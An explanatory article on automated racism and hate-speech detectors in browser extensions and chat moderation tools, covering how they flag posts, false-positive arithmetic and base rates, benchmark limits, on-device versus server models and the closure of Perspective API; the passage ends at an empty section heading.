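# Bias detectors in browser extensions and chat applications: false positives, user reports and moderation errors

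## What are bias detectors in browsers and chat applications, and how do they work?

Bias detectors are programs that score text for racist or otherwise prejudiced content and then act on the score, for instance by hiding a comment or stopping a chat message before it appears. Some are browser extensions, small programs that people add to Chrome or Firefox and that can read and alter the pages they visit. Others are filters built into chat services such as Discord and Twitch, or bots that the people running a chat have added to it. (The same phrase can also mean a test of whether an AI model is prejudiced, which is a separate subject.)

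A hate speech detector flagged this comment under a chess video on YouTube: "White's attack on Black is brutal. White is stomping all over Black's defenses." Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, looked for such cases after YouTube blocked a popular chess channel for up to a day. YouTube gave no specific reason, but the channel's owner suspected the talk of black against white. The researchers ran 681,995 comments from five chess channels through two detectors, one trained on tweets and the other on posts from a white supremacist forum. They then read 1,000 of the comments that at least one detector had flagged and found that 82.4% were harmless, 11.9% were hate speech, and the rest were unclear.

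Both detectors are old now. But the comment is harmless only because it is about chess, and neither sentence mentions the game.

### Racism, hate speech and toxicity

Racist content is text that demeans or attacks people because of their race, colour or ethnic origin, with or without a slur. Hate speech covers more targets. The definition that Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh adopt includes speech that disparages people for their race, ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, nationality, religion or similar characteristics. Researchers disagree about borderline cases. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) compares the definitions behind four research datasets. One excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual, while another covers abuse of any protected group. One explicitly exempts counter-speech (speech that answers, quotes or criticises hateful speech)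 and reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use to express solidarity or pride, while another has no rule about the writer's stance.

Toxicity differs from bias. Perspective API, a scoring service that Google is winding down, popularised the usual definition, which is that a comment is toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive someone out of a discussion. Swearing at a referee is toxic even though it has nothing to do with race. A racist comment might well get a low toxicity score if it is worded courteously, such as a polite paragraph arguing that some ethnic group should lose the vote.

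Many tools advertised as hate detectors measure toxicity, mostly because that is what the free models measure. Detoxify, a widely used open-source model, scores text for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, sexually explicit remarks and "identity attack". *Measuring Online Hate on 4chan using Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists race only under "identity attack", together with religion, sexual orientation, disability and gender, so Detoxify gives no separate score for racism. Two extensions on the Chrome Web Store show the same focus on toxicity. *Hate Speech Blocker* is advertised as blocking hate speech but relies on a ready-made model that detects things like threatening language and insults, and *HateBlocker* classifies comments as toxic or not.

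Researchers make the same substitution, sometimes with more care. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) used Perspective's toxicity score on about 20 million Hindi posts to study hostility towards India's Muslims. Because the score also picks up sexist and homophobic posts, the author repeated the analysis on political posts alone, where most of the toxic ones were anti-Muslim. This is a sensible fix, but it works only if the researcher already knows what the toxic posts on a platform are about. Most published error figures are for toxicity or hate speech in general, so they don't show how often detectors make mistakes about racism.

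### From web page to hidden post

When a browser loads a page it builds a tree of everything on it: headings, pictures, buttons, posts. This tree is the DOM (Document Object Model), and an extension with the right permission can read it and change it. The design document for *Toxic Content Filter*, an extension that hides toxic posts, sets out the whole route:

1. A short definition for each website gives the place of posts in the tree and the part of each post that is text. On a site without a definition the extension does nothing.
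2. The extension copies out the text of each post along with an identifier. Social media pages keep loading posts as the reader scrolls, so it also watches the tree for additions.
3. The texts from all open tabs join one queue, since a single copy of the model serves every tab. Posts that are visible in the active tab go first.
4. The model returns a probability that the text is toxic.
5. The extension compares that number with a threshold, the score above which it acts. The threshold starts at 0.80 and the user can move it. Below it, the post stays as it was. Above it, the post collapses into a line giving the score, with a button to show the text.

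The extension stores each score under a fingerprint of the text so that it doesn't have to score the same text twice. This affects errors because identical text gets the same score regardless of who wrote it or what they were replying to.

The same kind of model can also check a comment while the user is writing it. In *Part 2* of a guide for web developers, Nalpas (2024) describes a comment box that runs a toxicity model in the browser each time the user stops typing. If any score exceeds 0.9, the box shows a hint, but the user can always post the comment. The box never praises a comment for being clean, because the model inevitably misses some toxic comments, and praising those would send the wrong signal.

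*Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) explains that a Perspective score of 0.7 means roughly that seven readers in ten would find the comment toxic. The score doesn't measure how bad the comment is, so a mild remark that everybody finds rude can score higher than a vile one that only some readers understand. Different models also use different scales, so a threshold of 0.9 in one tool is not necessarily stricter than 0.8 in another.

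### From chat message to held message

A chat service can intervene before it delivers each message, but a moderation bot usually acts after delivery. The service notifies the bot of each new message (programmers call this notification an event), and the bot scores the text. If the score is too high, the bot sends the service a request to delete the message or mute the author. By then, people in the chat may have read the message. Twitch (2016), the live-streaming service, said it built its own filter because human moderators had the same problem.

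That filter, AutoMod, holds a flagged message and tells the sender that moderators will review it. The moderators then accept or reject it. The streamer chooses how strict the filter is, on a scale that now runs from 0 (no filtering) to 4. Outside programs can track these decisions, since Twitch's *EventSub Subscription Types* lists one event for a message that AutoMod holds and another for a change in that message's status.

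On Discord, where users run their own communities, a filter rule pairs a trigger with an action. Discord's *Auto Moderation* documentation gives the example of a rule that blocks any message containing a certain keyword before it is sent. A rule can also alert the moderators or time out the message's author. The keyword can match a whole word, the start or end of a word, or the same letters anywhere in the message. Discord also supplies three ready-made lists of commonly flagged words.

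Even careful matching can produce false positives when a blocked word also has harmless uses. A post on Twitch's developer forum, *Differences between automod.message.hold and automod.message.hold V2*, gives the example of a channel that blocks "woke" to keep out arguments about "woke games". The filter also stops a message from a viewer who says they just woke up, though moderators can let it through.

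### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless text that the tool flags. A false negative is a racist or hateful text that it misses. Suppose a tool reads 1,000 comments, of which 50 are hateful:

| | Hateful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 38 (false positives) | 78 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of hateful texts among all the texts the tool reads, here 5%. Recall is the share of hateful texts that it flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 38 of 950, or 4%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful, here 40 of 78, or about 51%. Almost half of the texts this tool flags are harmless, even though it flags only 4% of harmless texts, because harmless texts far outnumber hateful ones.

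People often confuse the false positive rate with measures related to precision. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh call their 82.4% a high false positive rate, but it is the share of flagged comments that were wrongly flagged, which is the complement of precision. The detector trained on tweets flagged 1.25% of the chess comments, so even if every flag were wrong, its false positive rate in the strict sense would be little more than 1%.

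With a higher threshold, a detector flags fewer harmless texts but misses more hateful ones. Nalpas chose 0.9 to avoid too many false positives. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* used 0.2 because a threshold of 0.1 caught more toxic posts but gave a worse F1 score, a number between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall.

### Word lists, trained classifiers and language models

The simplest detector is a word list. It only matches text against the list, so it takes little computing power and every flag is easy to explain. A short list of unambiguous slurs can be fairly precise, as *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) points out, but it misses hate speech that contains no slurs. Long lists also flag many messages that aren't hateful. The best-known was Hatebase, an online dictionary of hateful terms. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*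 (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues collected tweets containing Hatebase terms and had at least three people label each one. The majority label was hate speech for only 5% of the tweets. Most of the others were offensive but not hateful, and some were collected because Hatebase included the words "bird" and "charlie".

Ambiguous entries in a word list can greatly increase the number of comments it matches. Trujillo, Gruppi and colleagues (2020), in *What is BitChute?*, found a Hatebase term in 75% of comments on BitChute, a video site with very little moderation. The figure fell to 10% when they used a version of the list from which earlier researchers had removed ambiguous words, cutting it from 1,526 terms to 1,027. Neither figure measures hate speech, because nobody checked the comments one by one.

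A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. It can take account of the surrounding words, so if its training examples included chess discussions, it can treat "black" next to "queen" differently from "black" elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues trained an early classifier on their labelled tweets. It caught 61% of the hate speech, and 44% of the tweets it flagged as hate speech were flagged correctly. It tended to miss hateful tweets without slurs, such as one saying that only Anglo-Saxon Protestants had a right to live in the United States. Later classifiers use neural networks that process the whole sentence, but they still depend on their training examples. When Paschalides and colleagues tested two supervised classifiers on hate speech datasets that the classifiers had not been trained on, performance dropped by up to 54 points out of 100.

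The third kind is a large language model with a written policy. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) combines an instruction, the policy and the text into one prompt, has the model estimate the probability that the text breaks the policy, and applies a threshold. Such a model has general knowledge, including knowledge of chess, and its operator can change the rules by editing the written policy. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) tested models with two opposite policies for hate speech. Under the permissive policy, the model should remove only content that explicitly dehumanises people, and leave slurs that lack this intent. Under the strict policy, it should remove any slur regardless of intent, and "When in doubt, remove." A model that followed its policy would therefore remove a reclaimed slur only under the strict one.

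Someone who writes a policy can't assume that the model will follow it. Paschalides and colleagues gave models each dataset's own definition of hate speech and compared the results with a run without it. The definition changed up to 28% of a model's answers. The answers moved significantly closer to the human labels in 29% of the comparisons and away from them in another 29%. The labels are an imperfect measure of whether a model followed the definition, because the people who made them may not have followed it either.

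The strongest model in that comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, had a macro-F1 score of 0.976 on HateCheck, a set of short texts written to test hate speech detectors. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts. On two collections of real social media posts, the model scored 0.776 and 0.682. Obvious cases are therefore close to solved, but on real posts the models' labels still often differ from those of human labellers.

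When OpenAI released open models for policy-based labelling in October 2025, it acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Small models can also be good at following a policy. *CoPE* (2025) reports 89% precision and 93% recall for its model on its own hate speech test set.

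### What never reaches the detector

In *Toxic Content Filter*, the model receives each post as an identifier, text and a pointer to the post's place on the page, without the author, parent comment or pictures. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) observes that most hate speech detection research similarly treats information about the speaker as unavailable or already present in the words.

Whether a slur is reclaimed depends almost entirely on who uses it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested models on 300 posts containing the n-word or one of two other slurs. Members of the targeted communities had labelled the posts, answering a question that began "Suppose the author is in-group", because the text alone would not show whether the use was reclaimed. Chance and Chang also found that adding explicit definitions of reclaimed use changed the models' justifications more than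 their decisions.

The thread also matters, because a slur used among friends, or a quotation that the writer is about to condemn, looks like an attack when an extension reads it alone. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) therefore recommends looking at replies and thread structure. Text detectors miss words in images unless someone extracts them first, as the study of Hindi posts had to do. Irony is partly in the text, but Nalpas warns that the small model in her demonstration may struggle with it.

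Giving a classifier more context does not reliably reduce its errors. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* added a model of the user's identity and found no overall improvement. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used a language model to write background notes for each post. One post warned people how becoming a "groyper", a follower of a far-right movement, affects a person's life. The classifier flagged this warning as hateful when it came with a long note about groypers.

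Classifiers learn from examples labelled by people, who also miss context. One Twitter user asked why nobody boycotted an American football team over its racist name, and Davidson and colleagues' labellers marked the tweet as hate speech. They had probably skimmed it and seen the slur.

### What the tool does with a flag, and who pays for a mistake

If an extension hides a harmless post, the user misses it and the writer loses a reader, possibly without either knowing. A placeholder with a button to show the post makes the mistake easy to undo. *Lovefilter*, on the Chrome Web Store, blurs posts on X, gives a short reason and offers to show them anyway. It also leaves comments visible when something breaks, so a technical fault exposes the user to hate but doesn't hide what anyone wrote.

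Some detectors label text but leave it available. *Balon*, on the Chrome Web Store, covers a comment with a box showing a word that the user has prompted a model to return, and clicking the box removes it. A wrong label on a comment is a nuisance to one reader, but a wrong label on a person can do more harm. *Hate Meter Scanner*, also on the Chrome Web Store, searches social media profiles for hate speech keywords and shows users how much it found, so that they can check new friends or business associates. Someone who quoted a slur to object to it may lose a contact and never learn why.

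Fewer detectors rewrite text. *Detoxifyr*, a school science fair project on the Chrome Web Store, replaces toxic text with a milder version and shows the original when the reader clicks a button. When it makes a mistake, the reader sees words that the writer never wrote.

A mistaken warning to the writer does very little harm, because they can read it and post anyway. Mistakenly blocking a message for everyone does much more harm. The writer loses the whole audience, the others lose the message, and on a service like Twitch a moderator has to spend time correcting the error. A mistaken report affects strangers. *Don't Host Hate*, on the Chrome Web Store, helps users find the companies that keep a hateful website running and flag the site to them. If the user is wrong, the site's owner has to defend it and the company's staff have to resolve the complaint.

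By contrast, under almost all of these actions, false negatives affect the people the hateful text targets, because the text stays up and they may read it.

### From Hatebase to language models in the browser

Hatebase started on 25 March 2013 as a tool for spotting the early stages of genocide, according to The Sentinel Project's *Hatebase* page. Users recorded where they had found a term, and developers could connect their own software to the data. By its own account, it came to cover more than 95 languages. A loose list was good enough for its original purpose because a surge of ambiguous words in one region can still be a warning sign. Judging a single sentence is much harder, and Hatebase described vocabulary as "low-hanging fruit" compared with context.

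Some browser extensions checked users' own writing against Hatebase, a list of discriminatory terms. In October 2016, a plug-in called Hate Speech Blocker, unrelated to the later extension of that name, won a hackathon in London. It checked words as the user typed and explained why a term might give offence, but did not stop anyone from posting (VOA, *Hate Speech Plugin Gives Internet Trolls a Chance to Pause*, 2016). Type Above Hate followed in 2017. According to its Chrome Web Store page, *Type Above Hate*, it compared the user's own posts on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram with the Hatebase list and warned of discriminatory terms. It was last updated in January 2018. In 2022 Hatebase shut down its service for developers and kept only a browsable archive, so any tool that still looked words up there stopped working properly.

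By then developers could use trained classifiers. *Uptone*, on GitHub, collected tweets from the page, sent them to a neural network on a server and hid the ones the network classified as hateful. Extensions in 2026 use language models, sometimes the one built into Chrome. They have also begun to do more than hide content. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) describes one that helps the user write a reply to hate speech.

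Some tools still use word lists. *SafeView*, an extension on the Chrome Web Store, offers to blur "toxic, hateful, racist, or abusive comments" and does so by matching keywords the user types in.

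## Where does the text go, and who controls the model?

An extension can score text from a page on a remote server or on the user's own computer. ToxicTranslator, which rewrites offensive language more constructively, sends the passage the user selects to its developer's server, where a language model processes it. The developer also collects the user's email address, but promises not to store the text permanently. HateBlocker, which hides toxic comments on social media, uses Gemini Nano, a small language model that Chrome downloads and runs on the user's computer, so it doesn't send comments to a server for scoring.

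### Server or device

The clearest advantage of an on-device model, which runs on the user's own computer or phone, is privacy. When a tool uses a server, the operator receives the text, and the user has to trust the operator's promises about it. Developers who use Perspective API can set a "doNotStore" flag, which makes Google delete each comment after scoring it. But the developer makes that choice, and commenters will probably never hear of it.

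Scoring text on the device can still leave a record. *Toxicity Detector*, an extension in the Chrome Web Store, keeps a history of its detections on the computer, and parents can export that history as a file. *DetoxAI*, by Grisha UA, has a built-in filter but also accepts the user's own key to an AI service. If the user adds a key, other people's posts presumably go to that service.

Perspective was free. It answered in about a tenth of a second, according to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, and developers needed no powerful hardware of their own. An on-device model runs on the user's hardware, which also affects its speed. Gemini Nano requires at least 22 GB of free disk space, plus either a graphics processor with more than 4 GB of memory or a computer with 16 GB of memory and four processor cores (Google, 2024). Phones were still unsupported in May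 2026, according to Google's *An experimental polyfill for the Prompt API* (2026). Someone with an old laptop or only a phone therefore can't get this kind of privacy.

Perspective covers 18 languages, but not equally well. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. HateBlocker's maker calls Gemini Nano "English-first" and offers to translate comments on the device before classifying them. Translation helps with languages the model handles badly, but it can make an insult milder or harsher.

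Large models generally classify better than small ones, and the largest run only on servers, but server models can still perform poorly. On tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33 when researchers compared it with human labels for political incivility. Perspective measures something slightly different from incivility, which explains part of the low score. HateBlocker's maker and VibeGuard's developer report no error rates for their extensions, so users can't tell how much accuracy they give up for privacy.

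Errors are easier to fix on a server, because one correction reaches everybody. Perspective accepted corrected scores from the developers who used it. An on-device model repeats a mistake until a new version reaches each computer. But a server's operator can also introduce a new mistake for everybody at once, or turn the service off.

### What an extension can read

Wherever the scoring happens, the extension first has to read the page. Its developer lists the web addresses it needs access to, which Google calls "host permissions". If the extension works on every site, Chrome shows the user the warning "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit" before installation, according to Google's *Declare permissions and warn users*. If it works on a single site, the warning names only that site.

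A tool that hides posts has to read and change pages, even if that sounds alarming. A narrower permission gives an extension access to the current tab only after the user clicks the extension. That would suit a tool like ToxicTranslator, which works on a passage the user has chosen, but it's a poor fit for a filter meant to hide posts before anyone reads them.

A browser extension's permission to read a site usually covers more than the posts it is meant to score. If a social network shows private messages and closed groups at the same web address as public comments, the extension can read those too. The other people in those conversations never installed the extension or agreed to let it read their messages. Forum software can also expose private messages. A Perspective plug-in for the forum software Discourse has an optional setting that checks private messages and sends those it scores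 as toxic to moderators. With that setting on, a false positive shows moderators a harmless private conversation.

Users also have to rely on what developers disclose. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), an audit of AI assistants in browsers, describes an extension that gathered the content of websites, although its developer claimed to collect only names, email addresses and profile pictures.

Even an honest developer can sell an extension to someone else. QuickLens, a tool for searching with Google Lens, had about 7,000 users. Its developer offered it for sale in October 2025, two days after publishing it. Its ownership changed on 1 February 2026, and users received a malicious update on 17 February. QuickLens still worked as before, but it also stripped security protections from web pages and fetched new code from an outside server every five minutes, according to The Hacker News (2026).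 Another extension by the same developer, ShotBird, had a "Featured" badge in the Chrome Web Store. After its ownership changed, it showed users a fake Chrome update that installed software to steal passwords and anything they typed into forms.

A bias detector would be useful for a criminal to buy, although neither of these extensions was one. If an automatic update asks for new permissions, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees. But a filter that works on every site can already read and change every page, so a harmful update might not need new permissions. Someone who broke into the developer's account could publish such an update without buying the extension.

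A malicious extension can return to the store after being removed. An AI sidebar with a history of malicious code was back in the Chrome Web Store in August 2026. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that its operator had first released a clean version, apparently to build trust, and then added 21 lines of code that opened advertising links whenever the extension updated. Netskope counted hundreds of people a day receiving the malicious version (*AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates*, 2026).

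An abandoned extension is more likely to stop working than to turn malicious. Social networks often change their page structure, and an unmaintained filter then fails to find the posts. A filter also stops working if it depends on an outside service that closes, which is about to happen to every tool that still uses Perspective.

### The rise and closure of Perspective API

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017. A program sends it a short text and gets back scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity and related qualities such as insults, threats and attacks on identity. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media used it in their comment sections. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) explains that Jigsaw built it by training a large multilingual model and then using that model to train smaller ones for single languages.

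Perspective's toxicity score is usually read as the share of people who would find a text toxic, and its documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, supports this reading. Hartmann and colleagues dispute it because Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, far more than on a normal forum. They argue that the adjusted scores don't correspond to how many people would agree that a text is toxic. It seems safest to treat the share of people as what Jigsaw intended the score to measure. Perspective also ignored everything after the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its documentation, so an insult near the end of a long post had no effect on the score.

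Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without version numbers that users could cite or return to. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023, cited in Hartmann and colleagues) used a later version to rescore the unchanged texts in RealToxicityPrompts, a collection for testing language models. About 10,000 texts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic texts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.

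Some retraining was necessary, because slurs and coded language change. But without version numbers, a researcher who sees a forum's toxicity scores fall can't tell whether its members are behaving better or Jigsaw has changed the model.

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives two reasons: AI has advanced, leaving "less demand for a standalone tool", and Jigsaw wants to work on other problems. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and offers no direct help with migration.

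Any extension or plug-in that calls Perspective will stop getting scores. If the tool shows posts that have no score, the page will look normal and users may think nothing needed hiding. If it holds posts until they are scored, the discussion will stop. The Drupal page for a Perspective module by stborchert describes it as unsupported and obsolete. On the Discourse forum, the advice is to switch to the software's own AI features, which communities can adapt to their needs. One forum owner replied that the language model they had tried, Gemini Flash 2.0, wasn't good enough. Another user pointed out that the model was several versions out of date.

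Researchers will lose the ability to check old results. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 50 that measured online discussion with it and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Another 29 used it to filter toxic text out of training data. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the field became dependent on a tool it didn't control. Outsiders could measure Perspective's biases, such as its errors on minority speech, but couldn't explain them, because Jigsaw hadn't documented who labelled the tool's training data.

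If a company uses the toxicity classifier Perspective both to filter a language model's training data and to test the model, the test can't reveal the errors Perspective made in filtering. Suppose Perspective wrongly treats a dialect as toxic. The language model will see less of that dialect in training and use it less, so it will get a good score from Perspective partly because of the original mistake.

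Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to run their own tools, with published training data, fixed versions and funding from several institutions. In the meantime, they recommend open models with clear version numbers. They object to OpenAI's free moderation service because developers reach it through a name ending in "latest", and OpenAI can change the model behind that name. Detoxify avoids this problem because anyone can keep a copy, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, to preserve some of its record.

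The case against depending on closed services is convincing, but it doesn't show that Perspective was worse than its rivals. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. They also don't test any replacement, so we don't know whether a tool that researchers own would make fewer mistakes.

### Why a new model needs a new threshold

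Settings chosen for Perspective may not suit a replacement model, because scales differ from model to model, even within Perspective. The documentation for the Discourse plug-in suggests a threshold of about 0.9 for the standard toxicity model but says 0.7 is reasonable for the "severe toxicity" model, which reacts less to friendly swearing.

As a simplified example, suppose that Perspective's scores are accurate probabilities for a collection in which half the texts are toxic. A comment that scores 0.9 then has odds of 9 to 1 of being toxic. If only 5% of comments on a real forum are toxic, or one for every 19 harmless ones, the odds for the same comment fall to 9 to 19, a probability of about 32%.

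A new model with accurate probabilities for that forum would therefore score the comment at 0.32. If the forum's owner kept the threshold at 0.9, the new model would let through the comment and many others that Perspective used to flag. If the two models differed only in scale, the owner could fix this by lowering the threshold to 0.32.

When a new model replaces an old one, no formula can convert the old threshold into a new one, because the two models will disagree about which of two comments is worse. The forum's owner has to collect comments from the forum, have people label them, and choose a threshold that gives an acceptable balance of errors. An extension with settings such as "strict" and "lenient" has the same problem, because a new model can change what each setting flags.

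### HateBlocker and VibeGuard

An outside company can control a model even when it runs on the user's computer. HateBlocker's maker wrote the extension, but Google supplies the model and decides when to change it.

According to HateBlocker's Chrome Web Store page, the model download is about 1.5 GB, but 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI* (2026) describes a file of about 4 GB, which Chrome had downloaded without directly telling users. Google replied that it had offered the model since 2024 and was adding a setting to remove it.

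HateBlocker "fails open", leaving comments visible if the model is unsure or the classification fails. This prevents some false positives but causes more false negatives. Its maker says it catches obvious toxicity reliably but misses sarcasm and subtler attacks, especially in languages other than English. Users can choose among three sensitivity levels, or have flagged comments outlined instead of hidden to see what the tool would have hidden.

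The maker has much less control over the model. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that Chrome checks for a new version of the model when it starts, downloads it in the background and switches to it without interrupting the user. An extension can't detect which version it is using, though a user can look it up on an internal Chrome page. Chrome also chooses between a larger and a smaller model based on the computer's hardware. Two people with the same version of HateBlocker and the same settings could therefore find different comments hidden under the same video. If one of them reports a mistake, the maker may not be able to reproduce it.

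Chrome can also delete the model at any moment if the disk is nearly full. Since HateBlocker fails open, it would then presumably stop hiding comments. The extension's menu shows whether the model is available, but a user who doesn't open it might not notice.

Other browser makers have objected to this arrangement. Mozilla's Jake Archibald argues that developers adapt their instructions to the quirks of a particular model, according to CyberInsider. An instruction that works well with today's Gemini Nano could work badly with the next version. At a meeting of a W3C web standards group, one participant suggested a shared set of test cases to check that important uses still work when Chrome changes its model (W3C, 2026). These tests would help bias detectors only if they included cases like reclaimed slurs and quoted insults.

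VibeGuard, from August 2026, hides toxic posts on Reddit, X and Facebook. It also scores posts on the device, but its model comes inside the extension. For each release, the developer picks one exact revision of the model, and a file in the package records it. The file also records how the developer compressed the model, which can slightly change its scores, and which of its two outputs means "toxic". If someone mixed up the outputs, the extension would hide the harmless posts and show the toxic ones.

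With a fixed model, the same text should get the same score next month, so the developer can investigate a complaint and a researcher can repeat a test. But VibeGuard won't pick up new slurs or corrections until the developer releases another version. If the developer loses interest, the model will slowly go out of date.

Fixing the model also doesn't stop a malicious owner, who can update the extension to replace the model or add code that sends posts to a server.

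## How many of a detector's flags will be wrong?

HateBlocker and VibeGuard have no published error rates, but even with them, users couldn't work out how many flags are right from those rates alone. Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on the tool's recall and false positive rate. It also depends on the base rate, the share of text that is actually biased, which varies with where people use the tool.

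Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 posts are racist and that a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 9 of the 10 racist posts and about 50 (5%) of the 990 harmless ones. Only 9 of its roughly 59 flags are right, a precision of about 15%.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

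The table keeps the recall at 90% and changes the other two inputs, which are again illustrative:

| Racist texts per 1,000 | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 9 | about 50 | about 15% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | about 10 | about 48% |
| 1 (a friendly chat) | 1% | 0.9 | about 10 | about 8% |

In the friendly chat, the detector wrongly flags about as many messages as in the row above, but its precision is much lower because there is hardly any racism to find. At a precision of 8%, about 92% of the flags a moderator reviews will be wrong. The detector still lets 99% of harmless messages through, so a member who writes 100 of them can expect to lose about one.

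The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one in 1,100 harmless messages, for half the flags in that chat to be right.

### Base rates on a real platform

For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets sampled from a single day in September 2022. An average of 0.29% of tweets across eight languages were hateful under Twitter's own definition at the time. That figure covers every kind of hate speech, so racist tweets were rarer still. At that rate, if a detector caught 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about 79% of its flags would be wrong.

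They also estimate that someone reading a chronological feed would see roughly one hateful tweet every two days. At a rate of 0.29%, about one tweet in 345 is hateful, and the same detector would wrongly flag three or four of the others.

The measured share of hate speech depends a lot on how it is defined. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied tweets from the same day but also counted hatred of political groups, and found an average of 0.7%. The share ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. If the illustrative detector performed equally well in both countries, about 61% of its flags would be right in India and 15% in Kenya. It probably wouldn't perform equally well, because its error rates also depend on what people talk about. A chess channel, for example, has little hate speech but many harmless phrases, such as "attacking black", that a detector may wrongly flag.

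### What a score of 0.986 measures

Developers often advertise a detector by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled texts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) built an experimental browser extension around Detoxify, the open-source toxicity model. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, they report that Detoxify has an area under the ROC curve of 0.9864, just below the winning score in a 2018 competition to classify toxic comments.

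The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from its strictest setting to its most lenient. The area under the curve is 1 if every toxic text scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 if the scores are random. An area of 0.986 means that a randomly chosen toxic text will score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 98.6% of the time.

Neither axis depends on the base rate, because recall is calculated only from toxic texts and the false positive rate only from harmless ones. The area can therefore stay at 0.986 while precision falls from very high to very low. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) notes that researchers often blame misleading scores on this kind of imbalance between classes.

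A little arithmetic shows how weak the guarantee is. An area of 0.9864 means that, on average, 1.36% of harmless texts score higher than a toxic one. In a chat with 1 toxic message and 999 harmless ones, about 14 harmless messages would outscore the toxic one, and any threshold low enough to catch it would catch them too. (This is an average. A blatant insult might come first, and a veiled one might rank below a hundred harmless messages.)

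Even this assumes that the chat resembles the benchmark. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, tested three Detoxify models on four other collections of toxic and hateful text. The models' accuracy was between about 55% and 66%, where random guessing would get 50%. Some of these collections deliberately include hard cases, such as insults that contain no rude words, so an ordinary chat should be easier. But a score near 1 on one set of texts is evidently a poor guide to performance on another. A benchmark from 2018 also can't contain slurs and coded phrases that people have invented since.

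### From benchmarks to a day on Twitter

*HateDay* has the most direct comparison between benchmarks and real use. It tests detectors on HateCheck (the short texts written to test hate speech detectors), on existing research datasets, and on randomly chosen tweets. The measure is average precision, which averages a detector's precision over all levels of recall. These are the results for hate speech in English:

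| | HateCheck | Research datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 95.1% | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| Best open-source classifier | 82.2% | 38.2% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model | 88.5% | 38.8% | 4.6% |

Across all the languages, countries and models, the averages were 87.2%, 40% and 9.4%.

Some of this drop follows from the base rate alone. A detector that ranked texts at random would have an average precision close to the share of texts that are hateful, so even a useless detector scores higher on a dataset with more hate. With 0.7% of tweets hateful, an average precision of 9.4% is more than ten times better than chance. But users care about the flags they get, and no threshold gave the best detector both precision and recall above 50% for any language or country.

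Many of the false positives were rude but not hateful. Such tweets made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in the average sample and were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones. Other high-scoring tweets quoted hate speech, like one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Some differed from a hateful statement by only a few letters. Many replies were impossible to classify as hateful or not without seeing the tweet they answered.

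In 8 of the 12 language and country samples, racial hate made up a smaller share of the hateful tweets the detector missed than of hateful tweets overall, while hate over politics or gender usually made up a larger share. Tonneau and colleagues suspect that the training data is responsible, since research datasets contain too little political hate. Detectors did better where the targets of hate in those datasets resembled the targets in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76), and the amount of labelled data made no clear difference. These results don't measure how many accusations of racism were wrong.

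### Moving the threshold

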